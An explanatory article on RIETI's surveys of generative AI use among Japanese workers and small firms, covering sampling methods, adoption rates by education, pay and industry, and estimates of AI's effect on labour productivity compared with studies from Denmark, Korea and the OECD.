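# RIETI studies of generative AI use and worker productivity in Japan

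## RIETI and how its surveys ask about AI

The Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) is a policy research body attached to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The economist Masayuki Morikawa has done most of its studies of AI in the workplace. Since 2023 he has asked thousands of Japanese workers whether they use AI in their jobs, and used their answers to estimate how much AI has raised productivity across the whole economy. His estimate is small but has grown, from 0.5–0.6% as of October 2024 in *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity* (Morikawa 2024) to more than 1% in an April 2026 newspaper column, *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*

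Both figures come from workers' own answers to online questionnaires, so they depend heavily on who responded and exactly what Morikawa asked.

### The institute and its economist

RIETI opened in April 2001 as an incorporated administrative agency, then a new kind of Japanese public body with some flexibility over staff and budget. Its forerunner was an internal research branch of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, METI's predecessor (RIETI, 2009). RIETI is still closely tied to the ministry. It is funded mainly by METI's management grants, has its offices in the ministry's annex, and calls contributing to public policy its most important role (RIETI, 2025). In describing its mission, RIETI also says that work of this kind needs "a certain degree of independence from the government".

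The results show no sign of having been influenced by that arrangement, even though the Japanese government puts AI and semiconductors at the top of its list of 17 strategic sectors. The numbers are modest, and in the April 2026 column Morikawa calls his forecast a mechanical calculation from limited information, with considerable uncertainty.

RIETI publishes more than 160 research papers a year, most of them in its discussion paper series or a related series on current policy debates. A discussion paper is a study that has passed the institute's internal review and appears under its author's name. RIETI publishes these papers to make results public as quickly as possible and to stimulate further discussion, according to its *Research/Policy Papers* page. Each paper carries a notice that the views are solely the author's, so the estimates are Morikawa's and do not represent a position of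 RIETI or METI.

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), Morikawa joined the ministry in 1982 and in the 2000s headed its divisions for macroeconomic affairs and for industrial structure policy. He became RIETI's vice president in 2009, was its president from 2020 to 2024, and is now a Distinguished Senior Fellow there. Since 2023 he has also headed the Economic Research Institute of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry (JSPMI), which explains why two of the four surveys below concentrate on makers of machinery, electronics and vehicles. He had already surveyed workers about their own productivity when working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

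### Why he ran his own surveys

Economists who study industrial robots can use counts collected by the robot industry's associations, but there was no equivalent for AI. In *機械工業における企業・労働者のＡＩ利用*, a September 2024 column on the machinery industry, Morikawa (森川, 2024) noted that the United States and Europe had begun to collect data on firms' use of AI, while Japan's large government surveys did not yet give a comprehensive picture. One official Japanese innovation survey did ask firms about machine learning, but it could not show which workers used AI or what they gained from it.

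Researchers had also used experiments to measure how much AI helps with taxi driving, customer support, writing and programming. Because they controlled or tracked who received the AI tool, they could attribute the gain to it. But these are narrow tasks, and Morikawa objects that nobody can add up the results to get the effect on a whole economy. A survey across all occupations covers more kinds of work, though with less certainty about cause.

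Morikawa published his first results in March 2024 in a Japanese discussion paper, *日本企業・労働者のAI利用と生産性* (森川, 2024). An English version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Productivity* (2024), followed that October. He ended the Japanese paper with the hope that a large government survey would take over tracking AI use.

### Who answered

All four surveys drew respondents from the more than 2 million people registered with Rakuten Insight, a survey company owned by the online retailer Rakuten. Morikawa wrote the questionnaires. He commissioned the first two surveys with the help of public research grants, and JSPMI commissioned the other two.

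| Survey | Who took part | Workers analysed | Fit to the official workforce figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Workers aged 20 and over, all industries | 13,150 | Sample drawn to match sex and age |
| October 2024 | The same people, if still working | 8,269 | Carried over from 2023, less dropouts |
| November 2024 (JSPMI) | Workers aged 20 and over, one third from machinery | 6,947 | No matching on sex or age |
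| November 2025 (JSPMI) | Machinery workers from the November 2024 survey | 1,609 | Weights for sex, age and industry |

Morikawa selected respondents for the September 2023 survey to match the sex and age mix in the official Employment Status Survey, which Japan's Statistics Bureau carries out every five years, most recently in 2022. He calls the resulting sample representative of the entire Japanese workforce, but the method ensures this only for sex and age, not for education, occupation or industry. People who sign up to answer online questionnaires are also probably more comfortable with software than the average worker. If so, the surveys overstate AI use despite the matching. Morikawa found limited evidence of such a bias when he recalculated the 2024 results using the official share of workers in each industry. The productivity effects were slightly lower, and he concluded that his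 respondents tend to work in industries where AI use is high.

Dropout between the first two surveys lowered the measured rate of AI use, because younger people use AI most and were more likely to drop out. Of the 13,150 people who answered in 2023, 387 had left Rakuten Insight's pool a year later, another 4,130 did not reply, and 364 replied but were no longer working, which left 63% of the original group. Workers in their twenties made up 16.3% of the 2023 sample but only 11.1% of the 2024 one, compared with 15.0% in the Employment Status Survey. In 2023, 5.8% of the full sample used AI at work, compared with 5.3% of those who would answer again in 2024. The lower figure is the better baseline for comparing the two years.

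The JSPMI surveys form a separate series. Morikawa (2025) reports the first of them in *人工知能・ロボットと生産性・労働市場*. To have enough machinery workers to compare with everyone else, he recruited about a third of the sample from the machinery industry, which employs some 6% of Japanese workers. He set no quotas for sex or age, and the respondents lean towards men and people who are middle-aged or older. He warns that totals for this sample do not represent Japanese industry as a whole. In this survey, 11.7% of workers used AI, compared with 8.3% in the general survey a month earlier, and the extra machinery workers are one likely reason for the difference.

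A year later, Morikawa surveyed the 2,312 machinery workers in that sample again. *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa 2026) uses the 1,609 who replied and still worked in the industry. This time he corrected the imbalance by weighting. He sorted respondents into cells by sex, six age groups and five branches of machinery, then weighted each respondent by the official number of workers in their cell divided by the number of respondents in it. Women, who were underrepresented in the sample, therefore count for more in the averages. With up to 60 cells and 1,609 people, some cells must have few respondents, and those few can have a large effect on the averages.

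Weighting also cannot account for people who are missing from the panel altogether. Morikawa points out that the panel leaves out anyone who lost a job or entered the workforce between the two surveys. This gap matters for a study of AI because the panel would exclude workers whom AI had displaced.

### What he asked

In September 2023, RIETI asked respondents whether they used AI, including generative AI. They could answer that they used it at work, used it but not at work, or did not use it. Those who used it at work then estimated how much it raised the efficiency of their work compared with not using it. They could write in a percentage or tick a box saying that AI made no difference, which Morikawa recorded as zero.

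The survey in Morikawa's first paper did not measure how much people used AI. A clerk who asked a chatbot for one translation a month counted the same as a programmer who had an assistant open all day. Morikawa listed this as a limitation, along with the large differences in quality among systems called AI.

He filled the first gap in October 2024 by asking AI users, "What percentage of your overall tasks is performed using AI?" The answer, a number from 1 to 100, is the task share. He kept the efficiency question the same in substance, asking how much more efficient users felt their tasks were with AI than without it. That answer is the efficiency gain. Both questions appear again in the JSPMI surveys.

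From October 2024, respondents had to report an efficiency gain between 0 and 100%. Morikawa set the upper limit to exclude extreme answers, though he accepts that some people may more than double their efficiency. Only 1.7% of AI users in October 2024 and 1.3% in the 2025 machinery panel reached it. The lower limit, to which he pays less attention, may matter more. A worker whom AI slows down, for example by producing drafts that take longer to correct than to write, can only enter zero. About 4% of AI users in the 2025 panel entered zero, and it is unknown how many of them would have entered a negative number.

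In October 2024 Morikawa also changed the answer options on AI use. He dropped the category for people who used AI only outside work and asked non-users whether they expected to use it at work in the future. Those who did are classed as potential users. The first survey therefore has no figure for potential users, and the second has none for private use. In the November 2024 survey he asked separately about the employer's use of AI and the respondent's own, and asked when respondents had started. In November 2025 he divided potential users into those who expected to begin within five years and those who thought it would take longer.

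None of the surveys separates generative AI from other kinds of AI. The questions of September 2023, October 2024 and November 2025 refer to AI "including" generative AI, and the November 2024 question refers just to AI. A factory inspector whose camera system spots faulty parts and a lawyer who drafts letters with ChatGPT would both count as AI users. None of these rates therefore measures the share of Japanese workers who use ChatGPT, or generative AI in general.

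### From two percentages to productivity

Labour productivity is output per unit of labour, such as an hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. If a company buys AI software and its staff then produce 6% more in the same hours, labour productivity has risen by 6%, but TFP has risen by less because the company is also using more capital. Morikawa did not ask what the AI cost, which workers would seldom know, so he treats his results as effects on labour productivity.

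For each AI user he multiplies the two answers:

worker-level productivity effect = task share × efficiency gain

His example is a worker who uses AI for 30% of their tasks and does those tasks 20% more efficiently. He multiplies the two figures because the gain applies only to the tasks done with AI, so the worker is 6% more productive than without AI (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06). To calculate the effect on the whole economy, he averages this gain over all AI users and multiplies the average by the share of workers who use AI.

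The formula assumes that workers report the share of their current hours spent on tasks with AI. If a worker spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks and gets 20% more done in them, the week yields as much as 42.4 hours used to, which is the 6% gain in the example. But the worker may instead mean 30% of the job as it was before AI. In that case, 12 hours' worth of tasks now takes 10 hours and the whole job takes 38, so output per hour rises by 5.3%. The question's wording allows both readings. For most people the difference is trivial, but for someone who reports a 50% task share and a 100% efficiency gain, the first reading gives a 50% gain and the second 33%. Although such heavy users are rare, they raise an average disproportionately.

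Morikawa defends the method mainly on the grounds that it asks each AI user to compare their own work with and without AI, rather than comparing users with non-users. Users tend to be better educated and better paid, and are probably more productive to begin with, so a simple comparison of the two groups would attribute to AI advantages its users already had. However, workers must imagine doing the same job without AI and estimate the difference as a percentage, and Morikawa concedes that measurement errors are inevitable.

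## Who uses AI at work: worker surveys and firms' payment records

In September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 5.8% of the workers in Morikawa's first survey used AI in their jobs. The share rose to 8.3% by October 2024, and in an April 2026 column Morikawa put it at over 20%, more than triple the 2023 share.

ChatGPT seems to have made little difference to AI use at work at first. When Morikawa had earlier asked a somewhat broader question, whether people used AI or big data at work, 4.3% said they did in 2020 and 5.1% in 2021. In 2023 another 10.3% of workers used AI only outside their jobs, so private use was much more common than use at work.

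The figure of over 20% is the least documented of the three. Morikawa writes that the number of users more than doubled in a year, but he does not name the survey, so it is unclear which earlier rate he is using for comparison. An increase of that size is plausible, since use among the machinery workers he surveyed twice rose from 14.4% to 34.2% between November 2024 and November 2025. The column's figure appears to be his most recent for the whole workforce.

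The JSPMI survey of November 2024 put AI use at 11.7%, 3.4 percentage points above the rate a month earlier, which shows how much results can vary between samples. With samples this large, chance would normally produce a difference of no more than about one point. The survey's extra machinery workers explain only about half of the gap. Morikawa found that 16.1% of them used AI; the rate for everyone else in the survey was about 9.5%. If machinery workers were weighted to their true 6% share of the workforce, the overall rate would be about 9.9%.

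The remaining difference is harder to explain. The November sample had more men, who use AI more than women do, but it also had more older people, who use it less. Machinery workers gave almost the same answer in both months (15.7% in October), so the difference between the samples was mostly among people in other industries.

### Which workers use it

AI use rises steeply with education and pay. The table shows rates only for people who answered both general surveys, so dropouts don't affect the comparison. The figures come from the Japanese version of Morikawa's October 2024 study, which has a fuller breakdown for 2023 than the English version.

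| Group | Used AI at work, 2023 | Used AI at work, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| High school or less | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| University | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Graduate school | 11.3% | 20.1% |
| Earning under ¥5 million a year | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| ¥5 million to ¥9.99 million | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| ¥10 million or more | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| In their twenties | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| In their forties | 4.8% | 8.2% |
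| In their sixties | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Men | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Women | 3.5% | 6.2% |

Managers had the highest rate of use in 2024, at 13.7%, followed by sales representatives (11.0%), professional and engineering staff (10.6%) and clerical workers (8.0%). The rate was 4.5% in production jobs and 1.9% in cleaning, packaging and similar work. The study's English version is confusing on sales jobs because its text lists sales among the occupations where use is high, but its table gives 5.1% for "sales" and 11.0% for "trade-related" jobs. The Japanese labels show that the 5.1% is for people who sell in shops (販売職) and the 11.0% is for representatives who deal with clients (営業職).

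AI use varies just as much between industries. In information and communications, 23.9% of workers used AI, compared with 14.1% in banking and finance, 5.1% in construction, 4.0% in transport and 3.5% in healthcare. The whole sample included only 688 AI users, so the rates for small occupations and industries are based on very few of them.

Many of these characteristics go together, since well-paid people tend to have degrees and work in offices. To separate them, Morikawa estimated how much each one changes the probability of using AI when the others stay the same. Age, education and pay all mattered in 2024. A worker with a postgraduate degree was 10.4 percentage points more likely to use AI than an otherwise similar worker who had not gone beyond high school, and a university graduate was 3.4 points more likely. People in their twenties were 6.2 points more likely to use AI than those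 in their forties. Pay had a weaker effect, with a doubling of earnings adding about 1.8 points.

The gap between men and women disappeared in this analysis, which suggests that women used AI less because of the jobs they held. Other estimates are less clear. In his first paper, on the 2023 data, Morikawa found women about one percentage point less likely to use AI, after controls that did not include earnings. When earnings and working hours were added as controls, the gap shrank to 0.7 points and was only marginally significant. In the November 2024 survey, men were again more likely to use AI, even with earnings among the controls. However, Morikawa treated everything outside manufacturing as a single industry in that analysis, so the result may partly reflect the kinds of service work that women do.

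Users also earn much more than non-users. In 2023 the difference in annual earnings was 45.6%, which fell to 12.4% once Morikawa controlled for working hours, sex, age, education, employment type, industry, occupation and company size. The 12.4% does not measure how much AI raises pay. In a further estimate, people who used AI only outside their jobs earned about 8% more than similar non-users, and using AI at home is unlikely to have raised their salaries. People who take up new technology early probably differ in ways that his controls do not capture.

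### Whether AI will widen pay gaps

If AI makes people more productive and mainly well-paid people use it, it should widen the gap between high and low earners. Studies of individual tasks suggest it could instead narrow the gap, because the weakest performers gained most. RIETI's papers repeatedly cite three of these studies.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then at MIT, gave writing tasks to educated professionals in an online experiment and randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work of 18% higher quality, and less skilled writers gained more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant to help with their conversations. Output per worker rose by 13.8% on average, and most of the benefit went to beginners.

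The third study, by Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues, was on Japanese taxi drivers and did not involve generative AI. The drivers used a navigation system that predicted where they would find passengers. It reduced the time they spent driving empty and raised productivity by about 5% on average, with the gain concentrated among the less productive drivers. Of the three studies, only the writing study assigned the tool at random, so it provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect.

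Daiji Kawaguchi, a RIETI programme director who co-wrote the taxi study, accepts that AI narrows differences within an occupation. A system that learns from good performers and passes their methods to everyone else would have that effect. But in *AI and Employment*, a newspaper column from October 2025, he expects inequality to grow overall. Generative AI tends to be able to do the most in highly specialised occupations, so their productivity should rise further above that of other occupations. Differences between occupations account for a large part of wage inequality, so he thinks the widening between occupations will probably outweigh any narrowing within them.

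Morikawa reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who uses AI. In his 2024 data, users with less education and lower pay reported somewhat larger productivity gains than other users, much as in the task studies, although the difference was not statistically significant after controls. But fewer of these workers used AI, so their average gain was smaller when non-users were included. Weighted by earnings, that average was 0.39% for workers with a high-school education or less and 1.02% for those with postgraduate degrees.

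Morikawa says that AI may widen inequality for the time being. How long this lasts depends on whether other workers catch up, and they had made little progress by 2024. Postgraduates were about four and a half times as likely as the least educated group to use AI in 2023, and almost five times as likely in 2024.

The step from productivity to pay is the weaker part of the argument, because neither economist has shown that AI has changed Japanese wages. Kawaguchi himself cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked a Danish survey of AI use to administrative records and found no effect on users' incomes or working hours in 2023 and 2024. His forecast also assumes that AI assists skilled professionals more than it replaces them. He cites an American study in which employment and wages fell where AI could do the work without human help. If that happened in well-paid occupations, the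 pay gap between occupations could narrow.

In October 2024, 12.6% of Japanese AI users expected AI and robots to raise their future wages, while 18.0% expected a cut. Users were also more likely than workers in general to fear losing their jobs to the technology (26.2% compared with 16.8%).

### What small firms pay for

Workers' answers depend on what they remember and what they count as AI. *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs* (Konishi and Kubo, 2026) avoids both problems by using payment records from about 87,000 small and medium-sized firms that keep their accounts with Money Forward, a Japanese software company. Yoko Konishi is a senior fellow at RIETI, and both she and Takashi Kubo have posts at Money Forward's research institute.

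The firms had linked a bank account, credit card or electronic-money account to their bookkeeping, so the researchers could see which digital services they paid for each month from January 2022 to June 2025. A firm counted as a user in any month when it paid for a standalone generative AI service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. Konishi (2026), in *クラウド会計×5万人調査でみる生成AI活用の実態*, a RIETI seminar presentation, gives the rates for June 2025:

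| Industry | Firms paying for generative AI, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 40.0% |
| Education | 28.9% |
| Services | 24.3% |
| Retail | 21.3% |
| Manufacturing | 15.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 14.9% |
| Wholesale | 14.2% |
| Healthcare and welfare | 11.2% |
| Real estate | 9.3% |
| Restaurants | 9.1% |
| Construction | 6.5% |
| Transport | 5.9% |

The top figure may be slightly too high, because the highest monthly rate for any industry in the discussion paper's summary statistics is 38.9%. The industries rank in broadly the same order as Morikawa found among workers, with information and communications far ahead and construction and transport near the bottom. This order hardly changed over the period.

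About 22,000 firms in the payment records paid for generative AI at least once, and every industry had a cluster of first payments in early 2023. In information and communications, 10.4% of the firms that ever paid did so for the first time in the peak month, compared with 2–3% a month afterwards. In *How Has Generative AI Spread among Companies*, Konishi and Kubo conclude that firms were responding to the release of new AI models, and that this does not fit the usual S-curve, in which a technology spreads gradually as more companies become ready for it.

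Part of the cluster has a simpler explanation. OpenAI began selling a paid version of ChatGPT only in February 2023, so a firm that had used the free version since November 2022 would still appear as a new user that spring. The pattern of first payments also varied by industry. In construction, transport and healthcare, a larger wave came in early 2025, while retail, manufacturing and finance had two waves of about equal size.

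Konishi and Kubo compared payments for generative AI with payments for other software. They used monthly rates for the 12 industries and controlled for fixed differences between industries and for changes over time common to all of them. When the share of firms paying for design software was one percentage point higher, the share paying for generative AI was about 2.5 points higher, compared with 1.6 points for development software. The relationship was negative for office suites, communication tools and cloud infrastructure. The researchers suggest that creative work and trial and error call for a separate AI service, while routine office work can rely on AI features in existing software.

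The data only weakly support that guess, though it is a reasonable one. The design category includes the image generator Midjourney, and the development category includes the AI coding tool Cursor, so part of the relationship is between one kind of AI and another. The comparison also uses industry averages, which cannot show whether the same firms bought both.

Payment records also leave out much AI use. Free accounts do not appear in them, and AI features built into products such as Microsoft 365 appear only as a higher bill, if at all. The firms are also smaller than Japanese firms overall and more often in services or information technology, and all of them already pay for online accounting software. A payment shows that somebody at the firm had access to AI that month, but not how many people used it or for what.

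### Why the rates differ

Konishi's presentation also covers a survey she carried out in January 2026 with the research company Intage. Of the 51,824 respondents, 20,257 appear as users of generative AI at work. Konishi does not give a percentage, but these numbers work out to 39%, almost twice the rate of just over 20% in Morikawa's column a few months later. The 39% does not represent the Japanese workforce, because her sampling quotas took account of whether people had a job and earned at least ¥3 million a year. The 20,257 also come from a chart of when people first used AI, so they may include some who have since stopped, whereas Morikawa asks about current use.

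Payment records could miss a lot of AI use because they don't capture free accounts. In the same survey, only about one in six people who used generative AI privately paid for it (3,831 of 23,264). Firms may be more willing to pay than individuals, but many small businesses probably rely on free accounts too.

The main figures measure quite different things:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Rate |
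|---|---|---|---|
| Morikawa | October 2024 | Workers who use any AI at work | 8.3% |
| Morikawa (JSPMI) | November 2024 | Workers who use any AI at work, one third from machinery | 11.7% |
| Morikawa (JSPMI) | November 2024 | Workers in the same survey whose employer uses AI | 24.6% |
| Konishi and Kubo | June 2025 | Small firms paying for standalone generative AI | About 20%, averaging the industry rates by number of firms |
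| Konishi | January 2026 | Respondents listed as using generative AI at work | 39%, from the two counts above |
| Teikoku Databank | March 2026 | Firms that use generative AI | 34.5% |
| Morikawa | April 2026 | Workers who use AI at work | Over 20% |

Estimates of AI use differ mainly because of when they were made. Use was growing so quickly that a rate from 2024 is a poor guide to use in 2026. The next largest difference is between rates for firms and rates for workers. Rates for firms are usually higher because a company with 500 staff counts as a user if one department has adopted AI. In the JSPMI sample, 24.6% of workers said their employer used AI, but fewer than half as many used it themselves.

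Adoption figures also depend on whether they count only firms that pay for AI. The Teikoku Databank figure, which JST (2026), Japan's science and technology agency, reported in June, comes from asking 10,312 businesses whether they used generative AI. Even among those with five or fewer employees, 29.6% said they did. That is well above the roughly 20% of Money Forward's clients that were paying for it, although nine months of growth separate the two figures.

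The sources also differ on how AI use varies with company size, but their findings are compatible because the payment records contain few large companies. In those records, Konishi and Kubo found similar rates of AI use in firms with one to five employees and firms with six to 20, and rates only a few points higher in firms with 21 to 50. In the Teikoku Databank survey, use reached 63.6% among companies with more than 1,000 employees.

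A survey by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), a government-affiliated research body, matches the workforce more closely than any of these. JILPT questioned 22,000 employees online in May and June 2024. It used the 2020 census to set quotas for 2,200 combinations of occupation (11 groups), employment type (two), sex, age (five groups) and region (ten) (Toda 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan*). The results are in *ＡＩの職場導入による働き方への影響等に関する調査（労働者Webアンケート）結果* (JILPT 2025), and the OECD based its analysis of Japan on them. Morikawa's general survey matched only sex and age, but unlike JILPT's it included the self-employed.

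According to the OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace*, the share of employees using AI differed by 16.9 percentage points between companies with fewer than 20 workers and those with 10,000 or more. Compared with workers in hotels and restaurants, healthcare workers were less likely to use AI, while those in finance, manufacturing, and information and communications were more likely to. The pattern was similar in Morikawa's surveys.

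## Workers' estimates of their own gains, and the effect on the whole economy

In September 2023, workers who used AI in their jobs estimated that it made their work 21.8% more efficient on average. Almost twice as many people used AI only outside work. Morikawa calculated that productivity across the economy would rise by about 2–3% if they began using it on the job too. This group made up 10.3% of workers, and multiplying that share by 21.8% gives 2.2%.

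He also warned that the people who benefit most from AI may be the ones who already use it, and that technical or institutional obstacles keep it out of some industries and tasks. A more basic flaw was that the calculation treated the 21.8% as a gain on the whole job, which the 2024 task-share question corrected.

### The 2024 calculation

In the October 2024 survey, the 688 AI users said they used AI for 15.1% of their tasks on average and felt 25.9% more efficient in those tasks. This efficiency gain is close to the 2023 figure, which suggests that people in 2023 were also estimating their gains on tasks they did with AI, not across their whole jobs.

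Morikawa multiplied each AI user's estimated productivity gain on tasks done with AI by the share of their work those tasks made up, which gave an average gain of 5.6% per user. Since 8.3% of workers used AI, the estimated gain for the whole economy was 0.46%. Leaving out the task share would have raised that estimate to more than 2%.

Multiplying the two averages gives only 3.9%. Morikawa, in *The impact of artificial intelligence on macroeconomic productivity*, a January 2025 column, explains that users who report larger efficiency gains also use AI for more of their tasks. Suppose one worker uses AI for 5% of tasks with a 10% gain, and another uses it for 25% of tasks with a 40% gain. The averages are 15% and 25%, and their product is 3.75%. But the two workers' own effects are 0.5% and 10%, which average 5.25%. In general:

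mean worker-level effect = mean task share × mean efficiency gain + covariance of the two

The covariance measures how much the efficiency gain and the task share rise and fall together. In the 2024 data, each extra percentage point of efficiency gain was associated with a task share about 0.3 points higher, and the efficiency gain had a standard deviation of 22.9 points. The covariance is therefore roughly 0.3 × 0.229², or 1.6%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 3.9% and 5.6%.

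The result depends a good deal on a minority who report both heavy use and large gains, and some of their answers look odd. Users aged 70 and over had the highest averages of any age group, with a task share of 32.5% and an efficiency gain of 40%, although only 3.6% of workers that age used AI. They may be enthusiasts, or they may have entered numbers without much thought.

### Weighting by hours and pay

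The 0.46% figure gives every worker equal weight, regardless of hours worked. Morikawa also weighted workers by hours and by annual earnings. In the right-hand column, he corrects for having too many respondents from industries where AI use is high.

| How workers count | Survey respondents | With the official industry mix |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.46% | 0.42% |
| By hours worked | 0.50% | 0.46% |
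| By annual earnings | 0.58% | 0.50% |

The weighted effects are larger mainly because people with long hours and high pay are more likely to use AI. Morikawa prefers to weight by earnings because pay roughly reflects the value of what someone produces. A 4% gain for a worker on ¥10 million a year adds twice as much to the economy as the same gain for a worker on ¥5 million. His headline estimate is 0.5–0.6%. The lower end seems better because it corrects for a bias he identified.

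He multiplies the 0.58% by 0.535, labour's share of income in a US study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to get an effect on TFP of about 0.3%. The calculation treats AI as saving labour, which is only about half of what goes into production. It does not subtract what employers spend on AI.

The aggregate effect varies between groups of workers:

| Group | Weighted by hours | Weighted by earnings |
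|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| Vocational school | 0.43% | 0.46% |
| Junior college | 0.26% | 0.34% |
| University | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Graduate school | 0.86% | 1.02% |
| Earning under ¥5 million a year | 0.39% | 0.37% |
| ¥5 million to ¥9.99 million | 0.64% | 0.63% |
| ¥10 million or more | 0.72% | 0.75% |

The best-paid group was four times as likely to use AI as the lowest-paid group, but its aggregate effect was only about twice as large. Its users reported using AI for a smaller share of their tasks (11.7%, compared with 17.8%) and a smaller efficiency gain (22.7%, compared with 26.4%).

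The effect differs between industries mostly because some have more users. Weighted by earnings, it was 1.60% in information and communications, 0.94% in banking and finance, 0.31% in construction and 0.18% in wholesale. Information and communications had more users, but they reported almost the same task share and efficiency gain as users elsewhere.

Another 27.8% of workers were potential users. If they all adopted AI and gained as much as current users, they would add about 1.5% to labour productivity, bringing it to about 2% above the level without AI. The equivalent total for TFP is about 1.1%. These estimates are probably too high, since people who had started using AI in the past year reported smaller gains than those who had used it longer.

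### Why Morikawa asks the users themselves

Morikawa asks users about their own work because comparing them with non-users would count advantages the users already had as effects of AI. His 5.6% figure is how much more productive users think they are than they would be without AI, though the discussion paper describes it as the difference between users and non-users.

Morikawa's surveys of firms show that comparing users of a technology with non-users can be misleading. Tokyo Shoko Research surveyed firms with at least 50 regular employees for RIETI in early 2019, late 2021 and the winter of 2023–24. The share of firms using AI rose from 3% to 10% over the three surveys. After controlling for industry, size and survey year, firms that used AI had 8.8% higher total factor productivity (TFP) than firms that did not. The difference was 8.0% for big data and 2.9% for robots. But when Morikawa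 compared each firm with itself over time, none of these links was statistically significant. The 8.8% difference may largely reflect other characteristics of the firms that adopt AI.

However, this was a weak test, because the official data on firms' output and inputs ended in fiscal 2021 and Morikawa reused each firm's 2021 TFP for the final survey. A firm that adopted AI between the last two surveys would therefore show no change in productivity, even if its productivity had changed. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show any effect of the chatbots that now account for much of AI use.

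Danish data show a similar pattern among workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to monthly payroll records. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it did not. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release.

Another RIETI study looks at firms that develop AI. Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, matched a government survey of firms with patent records and treated AI-related patent applications as a sign of AI development. Productivity dipped around the time a firm began developing AI and improved afterwards. The link between AI development and productivity was stronger in large or already productive firms. Total employment did not fall significantly,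 but the share of highly skilled workers rose.

A temporary dip is consistent with firms first having to spend time and money reorganising around a new technology. It could also arise from when firms choose to develop AI, and Inui and colleagues make no strong causal claim. Their results are also weak evidence about ordinary users, since a company can subscribe to a chatbot without filing a patent.

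### How far to trust the answers

Few people have measured how long a task takes them with and without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard say that workers may overestimate their gains, and cite, among other evidence, an experiment with experienced software developers. Morikawa's surveys have no objective measure of output to check the answers against.

Morikawa's two surveys of late 2024 allow a partial check on whether users' estimates are consistent. In the November JSPMI survey, users reported a task share of 11.5% and an efficiency gain of 18.4%, well below October's 15.1% and 25.9%. The gap in the efficiency gain is far larger than chance would normally produce with several hundred users in each survey. The sample's unusual make-up does not explain it either, because the averages hardly changed when Morikawa weighted the November answers to match the workforce by industry, sex and age.

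Even so, the aggregate effect in November was similar, at 0.5% (0.4% weighted). The mean worker-level effect was 3.7% (3.9% weighted), but more people said they used AI. One plausible reason is that the November survey picked up more occasional users, who raise the rate of use and lower the average gain. The aggregate estimate therefore seems more dependable than the figures for individual users, at least as a summary of what workers believe.

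Saved time may not lead to more output, even if workers estimate it accurately. In a representative survey of Korean workers, Suh and Oh (2026), *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%, but that time savings had almost no correlation with changes in output. Workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job, which makes work more pleasant but doesn't raise measured productivity. If Japanese workers took half of their saved time this way, Morikawa's 0.58% figure would fall to about 0.3%.

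In Denmark, by contrast, about 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. People may be reluctant to tell a government statistics office that they are idle at work, but the difference from Korea is large. Morikawa writes that many workers in Japan use the saved time for tasks they could not otherwise have done. In his 2026 study of machinery workers, he infers this from the small share of tasks done with AI and does not report asking workers how they used the time.

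Danish payroll records show no sign of the gains in workers' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release and ruled out an average effect above 2% two years after the release. They found no effect on earnings even among workers who said they saved more than an hour a day. In an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the estimated average time saving was 3%.

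The Danish finding is weaker evidence against Morikawa's estimate than it may seem. If a worker becomes 3% more productive and the employer passes on half of the gain, pay rises by 1.5%, which the Danish study could not reliably detect. Employers may also keep the whole gain. The researchers could not check whether output rose because their data from firms' accounts ended in 2022. They do show that workers' reports of large time savings do not predict changes in their pay.

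Morikawa's estimate also leaves out the cost of AI. For a worker earning ¥5 million a year, a 5.6% gain is worth about ¥280,000, far more than an ordinary chatbot subscription costs. But employers may have to pay for custom systems, for training and for staff to check the results. In Denmark, quality review and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work that users described.

Among Danish workers who do not use AI, 4% reported extra work because of chatbots. Among teachers the figure was 10%, largely because they had to monitor and respond to pupils' use of AI. Morikawa's formula counts the effect on every non-user as zero. It also covers only labour saving, so it leaves out possible gains from new products that AI helps researchers to develop.

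### Estimates from other countries

Acemoglu uses a similar formula, multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the cost saving in each. He takes the savings from studies of individual tasks instead of asking workers about their own jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard report that, in the latest version, he predicts AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, or less than 0.7% in total. Morikawa calculates that Japan had already gained about 0.3% by October 2024.

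The comparison is loose because Acemoglu forecasts future growth, while Morikawa estimates a level already reached and includes the effect of older kinds of AI. But if both were right, Japan would have quickly achieved nearly half of what Acemoglu expects for the United States in a decade. Other forecasts are much higher. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD expect 0.25–0.6 points a year for the United States, and Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.1–1.2 points.

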